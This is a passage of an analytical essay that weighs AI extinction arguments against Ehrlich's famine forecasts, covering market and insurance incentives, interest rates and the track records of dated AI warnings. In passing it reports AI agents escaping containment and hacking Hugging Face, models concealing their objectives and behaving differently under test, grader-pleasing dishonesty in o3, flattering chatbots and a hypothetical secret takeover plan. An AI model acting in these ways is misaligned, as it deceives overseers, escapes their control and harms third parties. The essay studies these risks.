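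This is a good argument against the possibility of an AI that can foresee everything, but an AI may not need that much foresight to take over. A general can win a war without being able to predict next year's prices. Complexity is a bigger obstacle to a plan like Sable's, which has many steps and must stay secret through most of them. The AI, too, might have only one chance, because a failed attempt would alert everyone. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare several attempts at once, only one of which needs to work, but that helps only if nobody notices the early failures or if all the attempts happen together.

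People could also make each step harder. Kraus suggests tighter security at AI companies and biology labs, and cheap AI systems that watch the more capable ones. He thinks billions of capable AI agents may exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some could defend humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those agents might cooperate among themselves and leave people out. Who is right depends on the second premise. If developers can align most AIs, they will have very capable help against the few that go wrong, but otherwise each additional agent may be another opponent. Anyone who doubts the second premise therefore has good reason to doubt the fourth.

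### One attempt or many

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI to break down the arguments guests made on a popular technology podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the dangers are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot control a superintelligence in the long run. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun describes new technologies as a cat-and-mouse game in which countermeasures always follow. Yampolskiy answers that cybersecurity works that way because people survive their mistakes.

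MIRI says developers will have to solve many of the problems on the "first critical try". Engineers normally make AI behave by letting it fail, correcting it and trying again, but they can do this only with systems too weak to take over. MIRI compares testing these weaker systems to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

Kraus questions why there should be a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that could kill everyone. If abilities grow in small steps, each generation can help test the next, and lessons from earlier AIs should still apply. A similar reply is that people will have many chances to step in before an AI becomes that powerful, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention argument.

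Gradual progress does not entirely remove the problem, because there will still be a first time when an AI really could take control, and a system that behaves well only under supervision might behave differently then. This worry is more than theoretical, since the late o3 snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. But the same experiment revealed the problem in a model that was no threat to anyone, and Kraus hopes problems will keep being found this way.

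Real accidents have also given people chances to learn. In the summer of 2026, during an OpenAI experiment, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Newport blames the company for removing restrictions and containing the agents poorly. One of his readers noted similar escapes by models from Meta and from the Chinese developer of Kimi. Nobody died in these incidents, and the public learned about them. In the book's story, Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI even after years of plague. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic in 2025, and they seem even less realistic now that a government institute has been publishing results on the most capable models. People may notice a danger and still fail to stop it, but they are unlikely to be as oblivious as the people in the story.

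### Compared with the famine argument

Ehrlich feared a food shortage. When grain ran low, prices rose, farmers planted more and governments shipped grain, and no opponent was trying to defeat these responses. If the second and third premises hold, a misaligned superintelligence would look for a way around each defence. Pests and germs are an intermediate case, since they evolve resistance to chemicals and drugs but don't do so deliberately. The Green Revolution is therefore less reassuring about an opponent with goals of its own than about another shortage. If an AI has no lasting goals of its own, most of this difference disappears.

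A famine also eases as people die, because fewer are left to share the next harvest. Nothing similar would hold back a superintelligence that treated survivors as a threat or used up what they needed to live. That outcome would be worse than a famine, but the claim is also harder to establish, because it requires evidence that AI could kill people on every island and in every mountain village, as well as evidence that it could cause a terrible disaster.

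Food shortages develop over seasons, and relief grain had time to reach India in 1966, but the takeover in MIRI's account could be over before people understood what was happening. AI could still advance gradually in the years before a takeover, and anyone can follow the test results as they come out. But only eight months passed between the first success on AISI's easy range and the report on its hardest one, which left other institutions little time to react. By comparison, Brazil's new tin mines took most of a decade to change the market.

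One country can learn from another's famine. India survived its bad harvests in the 1960s, which served as a warning, and economists learned from Bangladesh's 1974 famine that people can starve even when there is enough food. Simon's confidence in human ingenuity depended on this kind of learning. People can learn from small AI accidents in the same way. Proponents of the extinction argument say these lessons might stop working once failures become fatal. That is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

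Ehrlich had censuses, birth rates and harvest figures, and critics could check his forecast against the same statistics. Superintelligence has no comparable measure, and researchers have to infer an AI's goals from its behaviour. Zero Energy measures one ability under particular conditions, and the o3 study measures one tendency. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so test results may not show how they behave otherwise. On this point the AI argument is weaker than Ehrlich's, because both sides have less to check it against, although Ehrlich's forecast failed despite good measurements.

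Both arguments extrapolate fast growth. Ehrlich projected the rise in population forward. MIRI sees that AI soon went far beyond human ability in games and other narrow tasks, and expects the same in science and war. Brookings objects that exponential growth in a finite system cannot last forever. That is true, but growth would only have to last until AI reached a dangerous level, and nobody knows where that is. Brookings also took signs of a slowdown in 2025 as evidence that superintelligence was remote. That was an extrapolation too, and evidence from the next year and a half counted against it.

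Ehrlich was right that population would keep growing, but he underestimated the rise in crop yields. Someone who expects AI to become more capable but assumes that safety methods will stay as they are could make the same mistake. The evidence that safety methods are improving is thin and mixed. OpenAI reports better behaviour from one model to the next, while Højmark and colleagues found that the tendency to try to satisfy the grader grew during training.

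## Whether market forces and innovation would also limit AI risk

Many optimists expect market forces to make AI safer. A company whose AI misbehaves will lose customers, so it has a reason to fix the problem even if its managers dismiss warnings of extinction. Similarly, farmers planted the new wheat in the 1960s because it paid better, and nobody had to persuade them that a famine was coming. Aiyar, in The Economic Times, expects human ingenuity to keep "rogue tech" in check.

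### Why companies would want safer AI

If an AI agent deletes a client's files, the client can switch to another supplier or sue. If $10 million of extra testing would prevent $50 million of likely damages, a company that cares only about profit will pay for the testing. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that a severe AI incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

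Insurers also have an interest in safety, because they pay for accidents. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent out inspectors because a burst boiler cost them more than an inspection. Insurers could similarly charge careful AI companies less and refuse to cover reckless ones.

Safety research can also improve products. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that came largely out of AI safety work, helped turn raw language models into usable chatbots. Customers can cause faults through such ratings and also get them corrected by complaining. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that many complained, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI traced the fault partly to training on users' ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

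Some readers of Deutsch are optimistic for a more general reason. They argue that scientific creativity means inventing explanations that no body of data contains, and that language models, however large, only recombine what people have written. In their view, a machine that could really create knowledge would be a person and would understand why killing people is wrong. The claim about language models is harder to defend now that AI has helped solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The claim about morality is reassuring only if a mind that understands a moral rule will also follow it, and many intelligent people have understood such rules and broken them.

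Deutsch's own point, that people can solve problems once they know enough, does not depend on any of this. It applies to AI safety as much as to any other problem, provided people learn what they need in time.

### What insurers have done so far

Many insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that remove cover for generative AI harms from ordinary business liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*,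 reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force in August and said no regulator-approved product existed to replace the lost cover.

Other policies do not mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that insurers were divided and had no clear standard, so customers may learn only after an accident whether they are covered.

The insurance broker Marsh opposes blanket AI exclusions in insurance policies. Its chief executive, John Doyle, reported "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer thinks that some AI risks are familiar perils in a new form and that others reveal gaps in existing policies. Studer is not certain that AI has created any risk that insurers have never considered.

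The small number of claims is mildly good news, since it suggests that ordinary AI accidents have not yet cost businesses much. It also gives insurers few past losses to base prices on. An exclusion still puts some pressure on AI companies, because a business that must bear its own losses will probably ask harder questions before it buys, but the insurer no longer has a reason to send an inspector.

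Insurance also works only when losses are spread out. If one house in a thousand burns down each year, the owners' premiums can cover the loss, but they couldn't if every house burned down on the same day. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry.

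### Why extinction is an externality

Liability has a similar limit, because a court cannot make a company pay more than it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. Even at $10 million per death, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, and Anthropic's cash would cover about 1.3 percent of it. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, the owners lose no more money if it is ten times worse.

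After an extinction there would be no court and nobody to sue. Nearly all of the loss would fall on people with no stake in the company responsible, so the risk is an externality, like the harm from leaded petrol. But many victims of lead poisoning survived and could press for new laws, whereas an extinction would leave nobody to do so.

An obvious objection is that the company's owners would die too. They could not escape extinction the way a factory owner can avoid smoke by living upwind, so self-interest gives them a reason to prevent it.

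Suppose a company can earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model six months early, and that the haste adds a 1 in 100,000 chance that everyone dies. The company is worth $1 trillion. Its 10,000 owners and staff value their own lives at $10 million each, or $100 billion in total. If they count only what they themselves would lose, the expected cost is

0.00001 × $1.1 trillion = $11 million

which is tiny next to $3 billion. If they valued everyone else's life as highly as their own, they would get

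0.00001 × 8.3 billion people × $10 million = $830 billion

or about 277 times the gain. Looking only after themselves, they would wait if the added risk were above roughly 1 in 370. Looking after everyone, they would wait if it were above 1 in 28 million.

This leaves out the customers, who also gain from an early release. If the model were worth another $30 billion to them, perhaps because it helped find a medicine sooner, the second threshold would become about 1 in 2.5 million, which is still almost 7,000 times stricter than the company's.

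The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure an added risk of 1 in 100,000. If the true risk is zero, the company imposes no externality by hurrying. The example only shows that self-interest is a weak safeguard against a small chance of killing everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the same trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction much more fully. It concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety and alignment research, though its results depend heavily on how much people dislike risk.

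### How a race changes the choice

Competition usually helps customers, but it can make caution more expensive. Suppose two companies share a market worth $10 billion. If they release their models at the same time, each earns $5 billion. If one releases first, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion. As before, each early release adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction.

| | The rival waits | The rival releases early |
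|---|---|---|
| **The company waits** | Earns $5 billion; no added risk | Earns $2 billion; risk of 1 in 100,000 |
| **The company releases early** | Earns $8 billion; risk of 1 in 100,000 | Earns $5 billion; risk of 2 in 100,000 |

The company and its rival face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $3 billion more by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both release early. Their sales are then the same as if both had waited, but the rest of the world bears twice the risk of a single early release.

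The result would change if customers rewarded caution. A bank might well wait six months for a model that had passed better tests, because it would suffer if the model leaked its clients' data. But it has much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of human extinction, since its own purchase would hardly affect that chance.

AI companies describe this pressure themselves. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors it might delay, restrict or withhold a model that needed more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) adds that the company's models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole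 industry did, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to help build better AI.

Companies list every risk they can think of in filings like this one, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic's mention of extinction is not a forecast. The filing's remarks about competition are more informative, because they concern a choice Anthropic faces with every new model. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the company may be more cautious than it told investors.

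Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan, and he continues to build it. This can be consistent, since someone who expects rivals to carry on may see little to gain from stopping alone. But his choice suggests that developers' fear for their own lives will not end a race to build AI.

### Using one AI to catch another

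In *New Podcast*, McBride introduces science writer Matt Ridley's argument that competition among AIs will protect people. Ridley says the world is already full of hostile agents, from computer viruses to coronaviruses, and none has taken over because they compete for the same resources. He expects the same of AI and advises people to "use an AI to catch an AI".

Ridley's argument is strongest against the idea of a single AI that quietly takes control of everything. Other AIs would have reasons to notice and resist it, and some would be working for people. A bank can already use AI to look for the weaknesses that a criminal's AI would exploit.

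The argument from competition is less convincing when applied to bystanders. Rival Māori groups in New Zealand competed for land and food, but they all hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, and together drove it to extinction. In the same way, several AIs competing for electricity and land could leave people without either, even if none of the AIs defeated the others. Biological and computer viruses are also a less reassuring example than they seem, because people have worked hard to defeat them with vaccines and software updates.

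An AI that checks other AIs has to be trustworthy as well. Anthropic warned investors that its models write a large share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. A second AI trained in the same way by the same company might have the same fault and fail to report it. Models from different companies would be better checkers, as long as their developers did not all make the same mistake.

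### What interest rates reveal

Simon and Ehrlich used metal prices to settle an argument. Some economists have tried something similar for AI with bond prices, which depend on what investors expect over the next few decades. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected either extinction or an enormous boom.

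The reasoning starts from a standard equation:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. The term ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, which includes the chance that they will be dead later. The term σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. If people expect to be much richer soon, or to die, they see less need to save, so lenders become scarce and interest rates rise.

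The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first worked out the numbers in an online essay. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, a jump in growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise the real rate from 3 to 31 percent. To show the effect of extinction risk, they imagine someone who expects a 50 percent chance that everyone will be dead in a year. If that person borrows $10, they expect only a 50 percent chance of having to pay it back, so the loan is a bargain at any interest rate below 100 percent.

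They then used a forecast that gave a 45 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043, meaning AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's. They assumed a 15 percent chance that it would be misaligned and kill everyone. In their model, these assumptions raised the 30-year real interest rate from 2.8 to 5.9 percent, but the actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the idea that such AI would arrive within ten years.

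Rates have risen a good deal since then. The American 30-year real rate was around 3 percent in August 2026, near its highest in 18 years (Robertson, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year real rate reached 2.91 percent on 2 December, up 1.06 percentage points in a year (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The original observation that rates are low is therefore out of date, but the rise is not enough to conclude that investors now expect a boom or an apocalypse.

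Robertson gives more ordinary causes. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and governments were also borrowing heavily. The economist Robin Brooks blames government borrowing. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he points out that the market's measure of very long-term rates did not fall when AI shares fell sharply in early November. This is reasonable evidence against AI as the cause, though it covers only one week.

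Other economists doubt that AI would raise rates at all. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI may make goods better, not just more plentiful. If a dollar will buy far better medicine in ten years than it does today, people have a reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the summary of a paper by Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which AI affects households differently. In that model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero.

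In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Long-term interest rates fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

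This is the opposite of what the simple equation predicts. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in a standard model, the average release would have lowered either investors' expectations of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. But they also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth and yields still fall, for example because the gains go to wealthy people who then buy more bonds. Investors seem to react to AI, but nobody can yet tell from bond prices what they believe.

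Even if the equation is right, it is not much use for detecting a modest risk. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, the minimum that Hubinger gives, is about 1 percent a year and would add only about one percentage point to the 10-year rate, which government borrowing could easily hide. A 90 percent chance would add about 23 points, and the rate has not risen by anything close to that. Bond prices are therefore decent evidence that investors do not expect almost certain doom within ten years, but they cannot refute Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent.

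Interest rates are also a poor guide to whether AI will turn out well or badly. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of misalignment in their model from 0 to 100 percent, the 30-year rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

Investors who expect extinction also have trouble making money from it. They could bet that interest rates will rise, but they profit only if other investors come to agree with them before the disaster, so they would gain nothing if it came overnight. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest borrowing to spend now, which benefits them even if the end is sudden. There is some evidence that people think this way about their own deaths. People who learn earlier that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But few people can borrow large sums for decades without making payments in the meantime, and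 anyone who thinks survival is possible has to plan to repay the loan.

### Harms that come with warnings

Market pressure works best on harms that are frequent, visible, and traceable to a particular company. Engineers and insurers can learn from harms that happen often, customers can leave when they see the harm, and victims can sue when they know who caused it.

| Harm | How often | Can people see it? | Can they trace it? | Likely pressure from markets |
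|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives poor or flattering answers | Often | Usually | Yes | Strong |
| An agent damages a customer's files | Fairly often | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| An agent escapes a test and attacks another company | A few known cases | Yes, once someone discovers it | Usually | Moderate |
| Criminals use a model to break into computers | Often | Yes | Often not to the model | Weak |
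| A model hides its aims from its developers | Unknown | No | Not until it acts | Weak |
| AI kills everyone | Never | Too late | Nobody is left to do so | None afterwards |

Escapes by AI systems from containment are a middle case. Saini reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed such escapes. The victims know whom to blame, and the publicity was bad for business, so both developers have good reason to build better containment.

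Hidden aims are harder for a market to deal with, because customers cannot punish a fault that the company has failed to find. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". A model that hides its aims well might even sell better than one that misbehaves openly.

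Optimists can reply that an AI able to kill everyone would probably follow many weaker ones that failed in smaller ways. Companies would have commercial reasons to fix those failures, and the fixes might prevent the large one too. This is the best version of the argument, but it works only if the small failures share a cause with the large one, companies fix that cause and not just the symptoms, and they have enough time to do so before the large failure happens.

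The flattery problem illustrates the second requirement. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which dealt with what customers had noticed. But withdrawing a flattering chatbot does not stop training from rewarding whatever pleases the grader, and in the experiments on o3, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Customers had far less reason to complain about this tendency, because a model that pleases its grader often pleases them as well.

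Having enough time may be the hardest condition to meet. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, as Ortutay reports. Business insurance policies usually run for a year, so on that timetable insurers would have about one chance to change their prices. Most lawsuits over earlier accidents would still be waiting for a verdict. If the same progress took twenty years, insurers could adjust their terms many times and courts could settle who pays for what.

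## AI warnings with dates and AI warnings with probabilities

Many of the best-known AI warnings have dates. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents has a deadline of September 2027, when his six to twelve months run out. Defenders of the AI warnings are therefore only partly right when they say, as they often do, that these warnings give probabilities and not dates, unlike Ehrlich's famine forecasts. Some of the people who avoid dates are also as certain as Ehrlich was.

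### Yudkowsky's forecasts

In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, would take off "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He did not mean this as a warning. According to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, he still expected his own team to build the first such system, and he later called forecasts of this kind a mistake. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later had second thoughts about the post's broader claim, on how far people should defer to Yudkowsky.

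His 2022 remark about kindergarten, which Pessimists Archive set beside Ehrlich's, also has a deadline. Most children conceived in 2022 will start kindergarten around 2028. But he said they had "a fair chance" of reaching it, so he won't be wrong if they do.

In 2023 he stopped mentioning years and became more certain. His *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called everyone's death the most likely result and even "the obvious thing that would happen", a line that Skeptic quotes. By the end of the article he had dropped "most likely" and wrote that "if we go ahead on this everyone will die".

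The title of his book with Soares likewise states with certainty what will happen but gives no date. MIRI is a little more specific about timing. In 2025 it said it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away.

Soares has since gone further than the book. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. That ten-year period ends in October 2036.

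### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is something between a story and a forecast. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and kills people with biological weapons in mid-2030, after which drones hunt down the survivors. Things turn out better in the "slowdown" ending. At the start of 2028, critics can fairly check whether superintelligence arrived, but the date given for extinction will still be two and a half years away.

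Pinker treats the scenario as a doomsday forecast. He has some grounds, because its authors called it their "best guess" and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. *The Limits to Growth* also mixed disclaimers with confident statements.

In November 2025, seven months after publication, the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, a forecaster might give superhuman AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that superhuman AI will not arrive that year. The median is 2029, the first year by which the chances add up to at least half.

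The note does not seem to be a retreat. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said on a podcast (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It seems that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, and they kept the story as it was. In a January 2026 clarification, which Longterm Wiki summarises, they said they had never been confident of 2027.

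Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the length of the coding tasks AI could handle was doubling every four months, not every five and a half (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again.

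The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. If 2027 ends without one and without a deliberate slowdown, they will have been wrong about what they thought likely.

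### The warnings of autumn 2026

Coxon's post in September gave the end of the decade as its date, and Hubinger's reply put the odds at more than 10 percent within ten years. Both posts appear in Marcus's rebuttal. Less than two weeks later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date in its headline.

Neither of them had said that. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's decade, only 3 or 4 percentage points would fall before 2030. This figure is rough, because Hubinger said "more than" 10 percent and may expect most of the danger early. Still, he did not forecast extinction by 2030, so reaching that year safely would not prove him wrong.

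Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while a similar 2024 resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg points out that repetition alone can make a claim seem plausible, whether or not it is true.

In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He gave no probability in that remark, and an AI could take over without killing everyone. In a post that Wennerberg quotes, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a number, but for a more loosely defined event. He put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage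 such as a major war.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given several estimates of the risk from AI. According to Lichtenberg, he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent when he left Google in 2023. MIRI quotes him as saying that 10 percent within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, but also that he actually thinks the existential risk is "more than 50%". These figures may refer to different events and periods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but it would be hard to hold him to any of them.

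| Who and when | What might happen | By when | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | A self-improving AI takes off | 2020, probably by 2010 | A guess, and wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Small children die before kindergarten | About 2028 | "A fair chance" that they live |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence | No date | Near certain |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI exterminates people | Mid-2030 | One of two endings |
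| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | September 2036 | More than 10 percent |
| Soares, October 2026 | Humanity comes to an end | October 2036 | Better than even |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Death, enslavement or severe disruption | November 2027 | Maybe 20 percent |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takes over | November 2029 | "High risk" |
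| Hinton, various | AI wipes out humanity | Within 20 years | 10 percent |
| Alexander, quoted by Pinker | AI wipes out humanity | No date | One in five to one in three |

Nine of these eleven AI warnings have some sort of deadline, but nobody in the table is nearly certain of extinction by a particular year. Soares comes closest. Ehrlich was nearly certain of mass famine in the 1970s, though he hedged later in the book.

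### Mueller's objection

Mueller thinks today's forecasters have simply become more careful about what they commit to. He compares them to Hans Morgenthau, a prominent political scientist who wrote in 1979 that the world was heading "ineluctably" for a nuclear third world war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Each year without such a war made Morgenthau's forecast look worse. Mueller calls AI alarmists "more cagey". He argues that if people are still here in ten years, few will remember the warnings, and those who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can claim they were 90 percent right.

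Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 percent and someone who puts it at zero both expect humanity to survive, though the second is more confident. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated chance and the outcome, counting extinction as 1 and survival as 0, so lower scores are better. If humanity survives the decade, the sceptic who said zero scores 0, the person who said 10 percent does only slightly worse at 0.01, and someone who said 90 percent scores 0.81.

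Mueller is right that a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent risks very little. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain every morning soon builds up a record, and if it rains on half of those days, the forecasts are clearly bad. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can build up such a record for it.

### What a quiet decade shows

Survival counts as evidence against a forecaster who warns of extinction, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. For example, a reader might start out thinking that a forecaster who gives extinction a 10 percent chance per decade is as likely to be right as a sceptic who says the chance is zero.

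If there are 200 possible worlds and the forecaster is right about the risk in 100 of them, 10 of those 100 end within the decade and 90 survive. In the other 100, the sceptic is right and all survive. The forecaster is therefore right in 90 of the 190 surviving worlds, or 47 percent. So a decade without disaster should lower the reader's belief in the forecaster only from 50 to 47 percent.

If the forecaster had said 90 percent, only 10 of that forecaster's 100 worlds would survive, out of 110 in all. Belief would drop from 50 to 9 percent. In general, for a stated chance p, belief after one quiet decade is

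(1 − p) / (2 − p)

| Stated chance per decade | Belief at the start | After one quiet decade | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50% | 47% | 42% |
| 50 percent | 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 90 percent | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |

At this rate, it would take 21 quiet decades to bring belief in the 10 percent forecaster below 10 percent, which is the serious version of Mueller's complaint. Survival alone won't discredit Hubinger's minimum within the lifetime of anyone alive today, but a quiet decade would considerably weaken confidence in Soares's forecast.

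In practice, the reader's own estimate of the risk matters more than who was right. That estimate starts at half of 10 percent, or 5 percent, for the coming decade, and ten years later it is 4.7 percent for the next one. A person who thought a 5 percent chance of extinction was worth a lot of effort to prevent has no reason to stop trying when the chance is 4.7 percent.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every decade and that the reader learns only that people are still alive. Neither assumption is realistic for AI.

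### The doctor and the drug

Scott Alexander illustrates rising risks with a story in an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A patient wants to take an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether 100 milligrams is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then advises against 250 milligrams, and later against 500, and the patient is fine each time. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

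Each time, the doctor said only that the next dose might be dangerous, and that was true. Alexander concludes that a warning of the form "this thing that will happen eventually might happen now" does not become a failed prediction when nothing happens. He sees the same pattern in AI, where people worried about models of a certain size, the models turned out to be safe, and critics mocked those people for worrying about the next size up.

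He also gives an example in which each new type of weapon the West sends to Ukraine carries a 2 percent chance of a Russian nuclear strike under one theory and no chance under another. Someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely should still give the first a 48.5 percent probability after the West sends three new types of weapon and no strike follows.

Alexander sets a limit on the argument with a character, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. They keep winning, and no dictatorship follows. Penny can't use the doctor's excuse, because every drug becomes toxic at some dose, but nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election. Listeners should start with an estimate of the chance and change it only when they get new evidence. They should lose trust in Penny slowly if she says 2 percent each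 time, and quickly if she says 98 percent.

AI resembles the drug more than the elections in that its abilities are growing. Alexander writes that it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500, which is hard to dispute now that models have broken into AISI's hardest test network. But a drug is bound to become poisonous at some dose, while a very capable AI might be safe if its developers had learned how to align it.

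Ehrlich could have used the doctor's argument too, since the world's population rose every year and at some number the food would have to run out. He missed that farmers were raising that limit faster than the population was growing. The doctor's argument excuses repeated AI warnings only if AI's abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them.

The doctor also claims much less than some of the people Alexander's argument might excuse. "We don't know that this dose is safe" could still be true after any number of safe doses, whereas a single safe superintelligence would disprove "If we go ahead on this everyone will die."

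### Forecasts that have already come due

Many people who warn about extinction also make smaller forecasts about what AI will be able to do and what harm it will cause in the meantime. These forecasts can be proven wrong within a year or two.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the first part of the scenario with what happened. The grades below are the group's own.

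| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rises from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of the year | 74.5 percent |
| The leading AI company's sales reach $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
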